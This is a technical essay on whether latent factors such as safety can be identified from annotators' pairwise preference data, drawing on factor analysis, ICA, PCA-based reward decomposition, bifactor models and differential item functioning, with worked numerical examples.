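Removing the indeterminacy requires further assumptions. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that a change of axes goes undetected only if it is consistent with both the assumed distribution of the factors and the assumed way the factors produce the data. Their theorem does not cover most discrete data, such as yes-or-no choices, but the distinction between the two assumptions is still useful for sorting the remedies.

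A K-by-K matrix has K² entries, so a model with K factors needs at least K² constraints. Cui and Xu (2026) explain this in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* for a class of models that includes logistic ones. Giving every factor a variance of one supplies K constraints, and requiring the factors to be uncorrelated supplies another K(K − 1)/2. This leaves K(K − 1)/2 angles of rotation undetermined, which is one angle for two factors and 45 for ten.

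Psychologists have chosen these angles since the 1930s by looking for axes that are easy to interpret. The most popular method is varimax, which Kaiser published in 1958. It maximises a quantity based on the fourth powers of the values to find perpendicular axes on which a few values are large and most are close to zero. Critics considered the result arbitrary. Anderson and Rubin had shown in 1956 that if the factors are Gaussian (follow a bell curve), all rotations fit the data equally well.

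The reason is geometric. Let s and h be the differences in safety and helpfulness, and suppose they are independent and Gaussian with a mean of zero and a variance of one. The density at the point (s, h) is then

e^(−(s² + h²)/2) / 2π,

which depends only on the point's distance from the centre. A plot of many comparisons would be a round cloud. Rotating it would make no difference, so it contains no clue to the original axes.

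Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, argue that the critics' objection applies only to Gaussian factors. Maxwell proved in 1860 that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that stays the same under every rotation. Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax can recover independent, heavy-tailed factors. They measure the tails by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for a heavy-tailed factor.

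For example, suppose two independent factors each have a variance of one. Each is zero in 90% of comparisons and equally likely to be √10 or −√10 in the rest. Each factor's average fourth power, which equals its kurtosis, is then 10. The two add up to 20 on the true axes but only 13 after a 45-degree rotation, so varimax selects the true axes. For two Gaussian factors with the same variance, the total is 6 at every angle.

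Such factors form streaks that radiate from the centre of a plot. Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in data recording which of 102,660 words appeared in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, and varimax lined them up with the axes.

Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on a similar idea. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA searches for the combinations of the data that are least Gaussian. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews the proof that this recovers independent non-Gaussian factors up to their order, sign and scale. Unlike varimax, ICA doesn't need heavy tails. One of the factors may be Gaussian, but two Gaussian factors could still be rotated into each other.

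In preference data, the annotators' weights seem unlikely to meet these conditions. Many small influences on a person's tastes could easily make the distribution of weights close to a bell curve. And if everyone gave safety the same weight, that weight would have no variance, so there would be no streak to find.

The differences between responses are more promising. Most everyday prompts involve no danger, so the two responses are equally safe, while a few pairs differ greatly. Rohe and Zeng prove that any factor that is zero more than five-sixths of the time is heavy-tailed, and the difference in safety could well meet this condition in a general-purpose dataset.

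The weakest assumption is that safety and helpfulness vary independently. A safer response is often safer because it leaves out what the user asked for. The risky comparisons would then fall along a diagonal, with helpfulness decreasing as safety increases. An axis fitted along that diagonal would measure refusal rather than safety, so an annotator who dislikes refusals would seem to dislike safety.

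The amount of data is less of a problem. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han and Zhang, 2022) shows that varimax needs on the order of k² observations to recover k factors, and more as the kurtosis approaches 3. For 100 factors, that is roughly 10,000 observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. But this calculation assumes that the rotated factors are observed without noise, and single choices are very noisy.

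These results also require the data to be a linear mixture of the factors, but a language model's internal representation of a text need not be one. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that independence is not enough to identify the factors if the mixture can be any smooth invertible function. For any variable computed from the data, one can construct a second that is independent of it, so countless pairs are independent just as the original factors are. Recovering the original factors requires further information, such as how they change over time.

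### Comparisons with known zeros

Psychologists more often allow their factors to be correlated. Cui and Xu quote Thurstone, a founder of factor analysis, who thought that requiring mental traits to be uncorrelated was as unnecessary as requiring height and weight to be. Researchers instead fix the axes using what they know about the test items. For example, if a question is designed to test only arithmetic, they can set its loading on vocabulary (how strongly it depends on that factor) to zero.

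In preference data, the items are comparisons and the loadings are the entries of D. A comparison has a zero loading on safety if its two responses are equally safe. Cui and Xu prove that if such zeros are the only constraints besides the scale, K correlated factors can be identified only if each factor has K − 1 items with zero loadings on it and linearly independent loadings on the other factors.

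A developer interested only in safety doesn't need zeros for every factor. Cui and Xu show that K − 1 suitable items are enough to determine one factor's loadings up to scale, whether or not the other factors are identifiable. With two factors, one comparison is enough. If two responses are equally safe but one is a unit more helpful, they differ by 0.71 on the axis that combines safety and helpfulness. So that axis can't be safety, even though Dev, Elena and Farid all weight it equally.

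Harmless prompts could supply many such comparisons. For example, two omelette recipes can differ in accuracy, length and tone and still be equally safe. But some other qualities may also vary only when a prompt is risky. Preachiness could be one, if lectures appear mainly in answers to dangerous requests. Cui and Xu give an example with three uncorrelated factors, two of which have zeros in the same place and can be rotated into each other by any angle. Safety and preachiness would be in the same position, and adding more harmless prompts would not separate them.

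Even if the developer has the right safety scores, the annotators' weights on safety can remain undetermined. An annotator with weights a on safety and b on helpfulness has the reward

a × safety + b × helpfulness = (a + b) × safety + b × (helpfulness − safety).

The safety scores are the same on both sides, but the second factor and the weight on safety are different. For Dev, Elena and Farid, a + b is 3 in each case, so a developer who used the right-hand side would conclude that they care equally about safety.

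A comparison between responses that differ only in safety would identify the safety axis. If they differ by one unit, each annotator's log-odds equal their weight on safety: 2 for Dev, 1 for Elena and 3 for Farid. Cui and Xu describe a design with one such "pure" item for each factor, which fixes the scale and direction of all the axes and allows the factors to be correlated in any way.

Response pairs that differ only in safety are much harder to find than harmless pairs. Deleting a dangerous instruction makes a response safer but usually less complete, and correcting a fatal dose also makes it more accurate. Developers would probably have to write pairs that differ only in safety deliberately, and someone would have to judge, without relying on the preference data, that the responses are equal in every other respect. Psychometricians make a similar judgement when they choose anchor items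 to put different groups on one scale.

### Principal components and the name "safety"

Luo and colleagues fix the axes of their Decomposed Reward Models with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the differences between chosen and rejected responses vary most. PCA requires the axes to be perpendicular and orders them from the largest variance to the smallest. It doesn't need known zeros or assumptions about tails. The axes are unique up to sign, as long as no two variances are equal.

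The paper describes the axes as interpretable, and suggests that one might correlate strongly with safety and another with humour. Luo and colleagues tested the first 100. With the larger of their two reward models, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the first axis was the most accurate of the 100 on safety questions, and also on ordinary chat, reasoning, scientific rigour and both benchmarks overall. A survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), describes this first axis as matching the majority's preference, which fits the results better than calling it a safety axis would.

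With the smaller reward model, based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the first and ninth axes tied for the best safety score at 74.5%. A conventionally trained single score reached 75.9%.

In another test, Luo and colleagues combined 100 axes, using 15 examples from each category to set the weights. With the Gemma model, the weights for chat questions were concentrated on the first few axes, but those for safety were spread much more evenly, which would be surprising if one axis measured safety. Axes drawn at random also did slightly better on safety than the principal components, by 80.0% to 78.3% with Gemma and 90.3% to 88.5% with Llama. The principal components did better overall with both models, and better on safety when an ordinary language model supplied the representations. They can evidently be useful for adapting to a category, but that is a prediction task, and it doesn't require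 the individual axes to mean anything.

We can't identify the safety axis by ranking components by variance, because the ranking depends on which comparisons are in the dataset. Suppose safety and helpfulness differences are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. The first principal component is then safety. If the developer adds harmless prompts until the share of comparisons involving any danger is an eighth of what it was, the variance of the safety differences falls to 0.5 and helpfulness becomes the first component, even though nobody's values have changed.

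Correlation causes a different problem because, if the two variances are equal, any nonzero correlation, even 0.01, puts the principal components at exactly 45 degrees to safety and helpfulness. One component is the sum of safety and helpfulness and the other is their difference, just like the rotated axes for Dev, Elena and Farid.

The annotators' choices also have very little influence on the axes, because the covariances barely depend on which response in a pair an annotator chose. If all the annotators had chosen at random, PCA would have found almost the same directions. The first axis probably predicts preferences well because Luo and colleagues took their representations from models already trained as reward models. Such a model's internal representations are likely to differ most in ways that its training rewarded.

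Luo and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for linking PCA to preference learning. They approximate the slope of the training objective for a preference direction w by replacing 1 − σ(x) with ½ + cx for small x, and conclude that the best w is a principal component. But c is −¼, and when c is negative, the resulting equation's only solution is w = 0. If w must have a length of one, the best w under the same approximation is the direction with the least variance. This makes sense because centring the differences removes the information about which way people's preferences point.

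Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine each axis by hand and that their method doesn't control what an axis means. The name "safety" is therefore based on the benchmark scores, and the same axis also scored highest on several other qualities.

### Separating what matters from what doesn't

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less ambitious separation. Its method, CausalRM, divides a response's representation into a block of 128 numbers that should determine the reward and a block of 512 that should contain everything irrelevant to it, such as length or flattering phrases. The reward model sees only the first block. A second model predicts people's preferences from the other block, and training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail.

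The separation seems to work fairly well. When the researchers replaced the correct final answer to a mathematics problem with a wrong one, CausalRM lowered the response's score 86% of the time, compared with 65% for a standard reward model. On a dialogue dataset, CausalRM was also more accurate than the standard model on both helpfulness comparisons (69.4% vs. 67.4%) and harmlessness comparisons (75.2% vs. 73.8%). Both gains came from the same block of 128 numbers, which has no separate part for safety.

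The paper also proves an identifiability theorem for data from several environments. The irrelevant qualities must vary enough between environments, while the reward depends on the relevant factors in the same way everywhere. The learned block must have the same distribution in every environment and contain everything needed to predict the reward, and the true relevant factors must contain nothing superfluous. Under these conditions, the learned block determines the relevant factors up to an invertible transformation.

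Groups of annotators with different tastes can't serve as the environments, because the reward would depend on the relevant factors differently in each group. For a mixed crowd, it is also unclear which factors belong in the irrelevant block. Length, for example, would belong there if nobody cared about it, but it affects the reward of someone who wants short answers.

If the conditions hold, the theorem separates the factors that affect the reward from those that don't, but it doesn't separate the relevant factors from one another. The invertible transformation can be nonlinear, so it leaves more freedom than the matrix R. Safety and helpfulness both affect the reward, so both belong in the first block. The 45-degree rotation that gave Dev, Elena and Farid equal weights is one of the transformations the theorem allows.

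## Can a value everyone shares be told apart from the average of their tastes?

### Moving tastes into the shared value

Suppose a developer knows that everyone gives safety the same weight, but still has no measure of safety. This rules out most of the rotations that leave predictions unchanged, because most of them would make the weights on the first axis unequal. One kind of freedom survives. If everyone's weight on safety is a, then for any list of numbers c,

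a·S + w_u·f = a·(S + c·f) + (w_u − a·c)·f.

On the right, everyone gives the weight a to a different value, S + c·f, and everyone's taste weights shift by the same amount to compensate. Each annotator's total reward is unchanged, so no comparison can distinguish the two sides, a problem called the shift ambiguity.

Three more annotators, Grace, Hugo and Imani, all give safety a weight of 2. Their weights on style, meaning how confident a response sounds, are 1, 3 and 5. In one comparison, the first response is one unit safer and sounds one unit less confident than the second. The log-odds of preferring the first response are 2 − 1 = 1 for Grace, 2 − 3 = −1 for Hugo and 2 − 5 = −3 for Imani, so they pick it 73%, 27% and 5% of the time. The average log-odds are −1. The average reward is therefore higher for the less safe response, even though all three annotators value safety equally.

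| Shared component | Remaining style weights (Grace, Hugo, Imani) | Shared difference in this comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × safety | 1, 3, 5 | 2 |
| 2 × safety + 1 × style | 0, 2, 4 | 1 |
| 2 × safety + 3 × style | −2, 0, 2 | −1 |
| 2 × safety + 5 × style | −4, −2, 0 | −3 |

Every row gives the same log-odds of 1, −1 and −3. The shared component is Grace's entire reward in the second row, Hugo's in the third and Imani's in the fourth. As with the common component in LoRe, any person's reward, including their tastes, can be mistaken for the value that everyone shares.

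Subtracting one annotator's log-odds from another's cancels the safety term S and leaves only the difference due to their tastes, (w_u − w_v)·Δf. If people's tastes vary enough, these differences determine the span of f, which is the set of all qualities that can be built by adding multiples of the disputed ones. The data then determine S except for its scale and any addition from that span.

The shared component is therefore identifiable when two responses are equal on every disputed quality, because c·Δf is then zero and the shift has no effect. A developer can find such comparisons in the data, because everyone has the same log-odds on them. For example, Grace, Hugo and Imani all have log-odds of 2 in favour of a response that is one unit safer than another and equally confident. The shift does have an effect when the safer response is also less confident, which is probably when a developer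 would most want to know what the shared value favours.

The method of Eldagla and colleagues, which splits each user's weights into a population term and a personal deviation, has this freedom. Adding something to the population term and subtracting it from every deviation changes no prediction. Their appendix on identifiability shows that rotation does not affect the population direction, but it doesn't discuss the shift. Two penalties in the training objective decide the matter: 0.01 times the squared length of the population direction p, and 10 times the average squared length of the deviations. If the users' full directions are v_u, the best p minimises

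0.01·|p|² + 10·(average of |v_u − p|²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = (10/10.01)·v̄, where v̄ is the average of the users' directions. The "shared" direction is this average, shortened by a tenth of a percent. If the two penalties were swapped and the users' directions stayed the same, the shared direction would be a thousandth as long as the average, and almost everything would count as personal.

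### Assumptions that would rule out the shift

The easiest assumption is that tastes average to zero. The shared component is then the average reward, which in the example is 2 × safety + 3 × style.

This makes the answer depend on who took part, even if nobody's values change. If Imani drops out, the average style weight falls from 3 to 2, and the shared component scores the two responses in the example equally. If somebody with Grace's tastes then joins, the average falls to 1.67, and the shared component scores the safer response a third of a point higher.

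Averaging over a stated population is a coherent aim. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which calibrates models that act as judges, defines the "ground-truth" preference for a pair of responses as the average over annotators drawn from a population. A developer who has chosen a population can also reweight an unbalanced sample to match it. But the result is that population's average reward, and *PEBS* (2026) notes that the "average rater" fitted by a pooled reward model does not correspond to any individual annotator. There is also little reason to expect tastes to average to zero. Some may cancel out, such as preferences for British or American spelling. A taste for useful answers won't cancel out because almost everyone has it to some degree, so its average would end up in the supposed safety component.

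Alternatively, the developer could require the shared component to be uncorrelated with every taste dimension across the comparisons. Exactly one shift achieves this, and it depends on which comparisons the annotators saw but not on which annotators took part. Suppose the differences in safety and style both have a variance of one and a correlation of −0.5, because safer responses tend to hedge. The combination that is uncorrelated with style is then safety + ½ × style, and the shared component becomes 2 × safety + style. A response that is one unit less safe and three units more confident than its rival would then score one point higher.

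If the developer then replaces half of the comparisons with harmless ones that vary just as much in style, the covariance halves and the shared component becomes 2 × safety + ½ × style. The requirement gives the right answer only if safety and style are uncorrelated in the dataset. A developer could try to make them uncorrelated, but would need a measure of safety to check.

A bound on the size of people's tastes gives a weaker but more defensible result, because it confines the shared difference to a range. Suppose the developer knows that nobody's weight on style exceeds 5 in either direction. In the original comparison, where the responses differ by one unit of style, Grace's log-odds of 1 mean that the shared difference is at least −4, and Imani's log-odds of −3 mean that it is at most 2. This range contains the true value of 2 but does not determine its sign. If the first response were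 four units safer instead of one, the log-odds would be 7, 5 and 3, and the shared difference would have to lie between 2 and 8. Taste could account for at most 5 of Grace's log-odds of 7, so the shared component must favour the safer response.

Bounds can therefore settle the comparisons with the largest safety gaps, and Lin and Brown's assumption of a large safety penalty works in a similar way. But the developer can learn from people's choices only how far apart their tastes are, so the bound must come from another source, and a wrong one would be misleading. For example, the style weights of Grace, Hugo and Imani span four units, so a bound of 2 would leave a single solution, with style weights of −2, 0 and 2. The developer would then conclude, with false precision, that the shared component is 2 × safety + 3 × style.

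Comparisons between items known to be equally safe would do better than any of these assumptions. If two omelette recipes are equally safe and one is a unit more confident, the log-odds of preferring it are 1, 3 and 5, which are the style weights. Any shift would make the shared component differ between the two recipes, so the developer can rule it out. As with rotation, if there are several tastes, the developer needs at least as many such comparisons as tastes, and their differences must be linearly independent.

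This correction assumes that people's tastes are the same for harmless and risky prompts. Imani may like a recipe to sound confident but want a doctor to sound less sure. If her style weight drops from 5 to 3 on medical questions, her log-odds in the original comparison are 2 − 3 = −1. A developer who corrects them with the style weight from the recipes estimates her safety weight as −1 + 5 = 4, twice its true value of 2.

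### Values that vary within every group

If people differ in how much they care about safety, their differences show up in the covariances of their answers. The developer can also divide the annotators into groups, for example by country, and use these covariances to look for dimensions along which people differ in every group.

De Vito, Bellio and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-study Factor Analysis*, developed a model of this kind to combine gene expression data from several studies. For preference data, a study becomes a group of annotators, a patient becomes an annotator, and a gene becomes a comparison that every group judges. The model splits the covariance table of group g into three parts:

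C_g = Φ·Φᵀ + Λ_g·Λ_gᵀ + Ψ_g.

The columns of Φ contain the comparisons' loadings on factors shared by all groups, and the columns of Λ_g contain their loadings on factors specific to group g. Ψ_g contains the noise in each comparison.

Here, a "shared" factor is a disagreement that recurs in every group, which differs from the four meanings of "common" discussed earlier. The model starts by subtracting the average answer to each comparison, so whatever a group agrees on disappears. If every country consisted of people like Grace, Hugo and Imani, the analysis would find one shared factor, style, and would not find safety.

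The split between shared and group-specific variance is not automatically identifiable. Suppose people's weights on safety have a variance of 3 in one group and 5 in another. The model can treat this as a shared variance of 3 plus an extra 0 and 2 in the two groups, a shared variance of 1 plus an extra 2 and 4, or no shared variance, with 3 and 5 in the groups. All three produce the same covariances. *Inferring Covariance Structure from Multiple Data Sources via Subspace Factor Analysis* (Chandra, Dunson and Xu, 2023) calls this problem information switching. In the extreme case, one can copy the columns of the shared loading matrix Φ into every group-specific matrix Λ_g and then set Φ to zero.

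They solve this by building each group's specific factors out of the shared dimensions and limiting the number of these factors. They also assume that each variable is equally noisy in every study. They prove that information switching is possible only if some direction belongs to every group's specific part, or if every group's specific part has fewer independent directions than the model allows. If there are at least as many shared dimensions as specific factors across all groups combined, information switching has zero probability under any continuous prior on the specific part.

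Counting dimensions is enough because two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share a line, whereas two lines drawn at random almost never coincide. Chandra and colleagues give an example with five variables, three shared dimensions and two studies with two specific factors each. The specific parts are two planes in three dimensions, and the line where they meet could equally well belong to the shared part. Using four shared dimensions and one specific factor per study removes the overlap.

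In the example with variances of 3 and 5, there is one shared dimension, so the condition allows one specific factor in total. The group with the smaller variance must then have no specific factor, so the shared variance is 3 and the other group's specific factor has a variance of 2.

The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of annotator groups grows. Ten groups with two specific tastes each would need at least 20 shared dimensions. Grouping PRISM's participants by country, with one specific taste for each of the 75 countries, would require at least 75. The data would also need many comparisons judged by the same people, since a covariance between two comparisons requires annotators who answered both. PRISM's participants rated responses in their own conversations, so few of them judged the same comparisons.

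Mauri, Anceschi and Dunson (2026) suggest in *Spectral decomposition-assisted multi-study factor analysis* that this limit on specific factors may be too restrictive when studies differ a lot. They instead require all shared and specific loadings to be linearly independent, and they rule out any direction that is even approximately common to the specific parts of all the studies. These conditions allow more specific factors than shared ones, but they require at least as many comparisons as there are factors in total.

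The method finds the directions in which each study varies, then averages the projections onto those directions across studies. A direction present in every study gets a value close to 1. With four studies, a direction present in only one, and at right angles to those in the other three, gets about ¼. For a developer, this means checking whether people in every group disagree along the same direction.

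Linear independence also means that two groups can't share a taste that other groups lack, which seems unrealistic. For example, annotators in Brazil and Mexico might be divided over formality while those in Japan are not. *Adaptive Partition Factor Analysis* (Bortolato and Canale, 2026) allows factors that apply to any subset of people and doesn't require the groups to be fixed in advance. Its model resists information switching if each specific factor is absent in at least one person and the specific factors' loadings are linearly independent.

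One application of the model used data on which of 50 bird species were present at 914 sites in Finland. The model found a factor that applied to only some of the sites, most of them urban, although it had no information on habitat. It might similarly find a taste shared by people with a trait nobody recorded. Group labels still help. In a simulation with 60 people, ten variables and three groups, the model with labels found the correct three shared factors on average. Without labels it found four, and the similarity between the estimated and true covariances fell from about 0.9 to between 0.69 and 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match.

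All of these models are linear. *Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (Moran and Krishnan, 2026) uses a neural network to map factors to data, and identifies the factors using anchor features, which are observed variables that depend on only one factor. Each factor needs at least two anchor features that rise or fall steadily with it and depend on it in the same way up to a multiplier. In preference data, every group would need at least two comparisons in which only safety matters, two in which only usefulness matters, and so on for every factor.

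A developer doesn't have to know in advance which comparisons are anchors, but could look for them in the correlation table. Two anchors for the same factor have proportional correlations with all the other variables, and the theorem assumes that no other pair does. Ensuring that anchors exist would be harder, because comparisons between options that differ only in safety are rare. The proofs cover measurements with normally distributed noise and certain kinds of counts, but not yes-or-no choices.

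The theorem recovers which variables each factor affects in each group. Moran and Krishnan define a factor as shared if it affects the same variables in every group. Suppose people in one country differ in how much they fear dangerous advice, and people in another differ in how much they resent being lectured. If both differences affect the same 20 comparisons, they are one shared factor under this definition.

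These methods also tend to treat factors as shared because that requires fewer parameters. With 100 comparisons and four groups, one shared factor takes about 100 loadings, while four group-specific copies take about 400. In simulations by De Vito and colleagues, the BIC, a common criterion for choosing between models, tended to select too many shared factors because it penalises extra parameters heavily. The AIC, which penalises them less, always selected the correct number, including when there were no shared factors. Moran and Krishnan rely on a similar preference, using a prior that penalises repeating the same factor for each group. This is a sensible way to break ties, but a developer who wants to test whether a factor is shared should know that the method is biased towards finding that it is.

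### One factor across many topics

Another approach divides the comparisons into groups, rather than the annotators. Psychologists have used the bifactor model since 1937 for tests in which one ability affects every answer and others affect only some. In a reading test with several passages and a few questions on each, general reading ability affects every answer, while familiarity with a passage's subject affects only the answers about that passage. The model has a single general factor, plus a group factor for each group of questions.

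For preference data, the sets could be topics such as medicine, law and chemistry. An annotator's log-odds on a comparison from one topic would be

d + ΔS·a_u + Δt·b_u,

where a_u is now the annotator's deviation from the average weight on the general factor S, and b_u is the deviation from the average weight on t, a quality that matters only in that topic. The constant d is the average answer. It absorbs everything that all annotators weight equally, together with the average taste, so the bifactor model leaves the shift ambiguity of equal weights untouched.

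*Identifiability of Bifactor Models* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows exactly when the loadings are unique. In the standard model, all the factors are uncorrelated, and each topic needs at least three comparisons that depend on its own factor. At least three topics must also contain a comparison that depends on the general factor. Two such topics are enough if one of them can be split into two sets of comparisons, each with linearly independent loadings on the general factor and the topic factor, which takes at least four comparisons. The minimum is therefore nine comparisons in three topics, or seven in two, all judged by the same large group of annotators.

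Three topics are needed to work out the general loadings because comparisons from different topics covary only through the general factor. Suppose one comparison each from medicine, law and chemistry have general loadings of 1, 2 and 3, and the factor has a variance of one. The covariances are 1 × 2 = 2, 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. Multiplying the two that involve medicine and dividing by the third gives 2 × 3 / 6 = 1, the square of the medical loading. With just medicine and law, the developer would know only that the two loadings multiply to 2. Once the developer knows the general loadings, they can subtract the general factor's contribution from the covariances within a topic. What remains comes from the topic factor, and the same calculation gives its loadings if the topic has three comparisons.

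Fang and colleagues also consider topic factors that correlate with one another, as they would if people who like detailed medical answers also like detailed legal ones. Separating the general factor from the topic factors then requires at least two topics with comparisons that depend on the general factor and the topic factor in different proportions, though this alone is not sufficient. If the difference in detail were always twice the difference in safety in medical comparisons, nobody could tell which one an annotator was responding to. One sufficient set of conditions requires three such topics, with three comparisons each.

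All these results assume that the general factor is uncorrelated with the topic factors. Qiao, Chen and Ying (2024), in *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis*, note that without this assumption the rotation problem returns. The algebra is the same as for the shift:

ΔS·a_u + Δt·b_u = (ΔS + c·Δt)·a_u + Δt·(b_u − c·a_u).

Assuming that a_u and b_u are uncorrelated rules out the right-hand side for any nonzero c, because b_u − c·a_u would then be correlated with a_u. This works only if a_u varies across annotators. If everyone gives safety the same weight, a_u is zero for every annotator and the assumption has no effect.

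The assumption is doubtful for preferences. People who worry more about dangerous medical advice may well care less about completeness. Suppose each extra unit of weight on safety goes with half a unit less on completeness. Then b_u + ½·a_u is uncorrelated with a_u, so fitting the model would give c = −½, and the general factor in medicine would be safety − ½ × completeness. Of two equally safe answers, one that was two units more complete would score one point lower. The unique solution can therefore be wrong even when all the conditions for identifiability hold.

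The developer doesn't need to know which comparisons belong together, because Qiao and colleagues recover the sets from the data. They require that each comparison depend on at most one group factor, and prove that under mild conditions the answer is unique up to the factors' signs and the order of the group factors. But tastes often cross topics. If a liking for confident answers affects medicine, law and chemistry alike, it is a second general factor. An extension, the two-tier model, allows several general factors, but the developer then needs to know which loadings are zero to stop those factors from rotating into each other.

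For yes-or-no answers, Fang and colleagues prove their results for the normal curve and leave out the logistic curve, which they describe as more complex. The Bradley–Terry model is logistic, so their theorems do not strictly cover it.

A good fit is weak evidence that the bifactor structure is right. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the bifactor model tends to fit better than competing models of the same kind, whatever process produced the data.

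### What the general factor might be

Even if all the conditions hold and the data determine a general factor that runs through every topic and varies in every country, that factor might be safety, overall quality or agreeableness. It might be quality if some people are pickier than others about accuracy and clear writing on every topic, or agreeableness if people differ in how much they like responses that go along with the user. All three fit the mathematical description of a general factor equally well.

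A general factor in the data might not be a value, because careful annotators have larger weights on everything. Suppose everyone has the same reward function, and two responses differ in reward by m. Annotator u's log-odds of preferring one to the other are k_u·m, where k_u measures how carefully that person chooses. Subtracting the average across annotators leaves (k_u − k̄)·m, which is a general factor that loads on every comparison in every topic, with a loading equal to that comparison's m.

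A developer can partly check for this, because these loadings are proportional to the average log-odds. If a supposed safety factor's loadings closely track that average, differences in care are a simpler explanation. The check isn't conclusive, because a value that dominated the average reward would produce much the same pattern.

The same difficulty arises when annotators all give another quality the same weight. If Grace, Hugo and Imani all gave grammatical writing a weight of 2 as well, their shared component would be 2 × safety + 2 × grammar, even with the shift ruled out. Because neither weight varies between annotators, comparing them could not separate safety from grammar.

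Comparing the factor with a concept direction, as Eldagla and colleagues did with their population direction, would not show whether to call it "safety" or "values". Their directions for those two concepts had a cosine similarity of 0.98 (about 11 degrees apart), so a factor closely aligned with one would be almost as closely aligned with the other. By one measure, their whole set of eleven directions had no more variety than three or four independent ones. Telling safety and values apart would require responses that rate differently on the two. For example, advice on safer drug use can prevent an overdose and still offend an annotator who objects to drug use.

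## Can groups of annotators read the same comparison differently?

The model of a mixed crowd gives each response one safety score and lets people differ only in how much weight they put on it. It therefore assumes that everyone who judges a comparison understands it the same way. If some annotators misread a response or think the question is about something else, the model will treat their misreading as a difference in values.

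### From exam questions to comparisons

Educational testers have long faced the same problem. A mathematics question about cricket scores may be harder for students who have never watched cricket than for equally able students who have. Such a question shows differential item functioning (DIF), which means that people from two groups answer it differently although they have the same level of the trait it should measure. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes how test makers look for a small number of these questions, which experts then rewrite or remove.

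Average scores can differ without DIF, because one group may know more mathematics. Wallin and Huang's (2026) review, *Differential Item Functioning*, uses the standard term "impact" for a real difference in the trait. Impact makes every question harder for the weaker group, while DIF affects particular questions.

In preference data, a comparison takes the place of the exam question, choosing the safer response takes the place of a correct answer, and an annotator's weight on safety takes the place of ability. Let annotator u belong to group g. The log-odds that u chooses the safer response in comparison m are then

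a_u·ΔS_m + w_u·Δf_m + γ_gm.

The new term γ_gm is the DIF. It is zero for a reference group, here group A. If it is −1 for group B, the odds that a member of group B chooses the safer response are 2.7 times lower than for a member of group A with the same weights.

This kind of DIF is uniform, because the gap in log-odds between the groups is the same however much a person cares about safety. It could arise if the safer response sounds rude in translation and everyone in group B marks it down for rudeness. Suppose the response is one unit safer than its rival and the two are otherwise equal. Annotators with a safety weight of 1 choose it 73% of the time in group A and 50% in group B. With a weight of 3, the figures are 95% and 88%.

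DIF is non-uniform if the gap between groups depends on the trait. Suppose the riskier response recommends too much acetaminophen, and annotators in group B know the drug as paracetamol. If they don't recognise the name, they may perceive only half of the difference in safety between the responses. Those with a safety weight of 1 then choose the safer response 62% of the time instead of 73%, and those with a weight of 3 choose it 82% of the time instead of 95%. Someone who doesn't care about safety chooses as before. To represent this, the model needs another term proportional to a_u, here −½·a_u.

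### Five comparisons with two explanations

Suppose two groups have the same tastes and judge five comparisons, each with a safety gap of one unit. Group B's log-odds of choosing the safer response are 1 lower than group A's in each of the first four comparisons and equal to group A's in the fifth. One explanation is that group B cares less about safety and the fifth comparison is odd. Another is that the groups care equally about safety and the first four are odd.

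| Group B's average safety weight, relative to group A's | γ in comparisons 1–4 | γ in comparison 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 lower | 0 | +1 |
| ½ lower | −½ | +½ |
| Equal | −1 | 0 |

Every row gives the same log-odds for every annotator, because for any number k,

a_u·ΔS_m + γ_gm = (a_u − k)·ΔS_m + (γ_gm + k·ΔS_m).

Lowering the weights of everyone in group B by k and raising each γ by k times the safety gap changes no prediction. The algebra resembles that of the shift ambiguity, but here the developer can't tell a group's values from its reading of particular comparisons. More annotators would not help. Chen and colleagues note that in their model with one trait, two groups and uniform DIF, this shift is the only ambiguity left once there are at least three items and both groups are very large. Whether group B cares less about safety still depends on the size of that shift, which the data can't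 determine.

If group B really cares less about safety, a personalised system might give its members riskier answers. If the groups care equally, the developer should find out what is wrong with four of the comparisons and leave the safety weight unchanged.

The data do determine how much γ differs between comparisons. In every row of the table, γ is 1 higher in the fifth comparison than in the others. The developer therefore knows that the groups don't read all five comparisons in the same way, but not which comparisons they read differently.

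### Choosing an anchor

An anchor item is one the analyst assumes works the same way in every group, so its γ is zero. If the fifth comparison is the anchor, the groups care equally about safety. If the first is the anchor, group B cares less. Using both as anchors would make the model fit badly, because no value of k sets both terms to zero. The misfit would show that at least one anchor is wrong, but not which one.

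The choice of anchor can greatly change how many questions seem to differ in difficulty between groups. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (Zeileis, 2024) analyses a mathematics exam that 729 students at the University of Innsbruck took in two back-to-back sessions. Each session had 13 questions on the same topics, but some of the questions differed between sessions. With question 1 as the anchor, almost all the others seemed to differ in difficulty between the sessions, but with question 10 as the anchor, only three did. Zeileis preferred question 10 because of its content, since both sessions had solved a system of three linear equations from the same template, with only the coefficients changed.

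Measuring a difference in how much two groups care about safety requires anchor pairs whose responses differ in safety. Pairs of equally safe omelette recipes can help fix the direction of a safety axis, but ΔS_m is zero for them, so k·ΔS_m is zero for any k and the pairs are compatible with any difference between the groups. A useful anchor would be a pair in which one response is clearly more dangerous and annotators in both groups understand the danger equally well.

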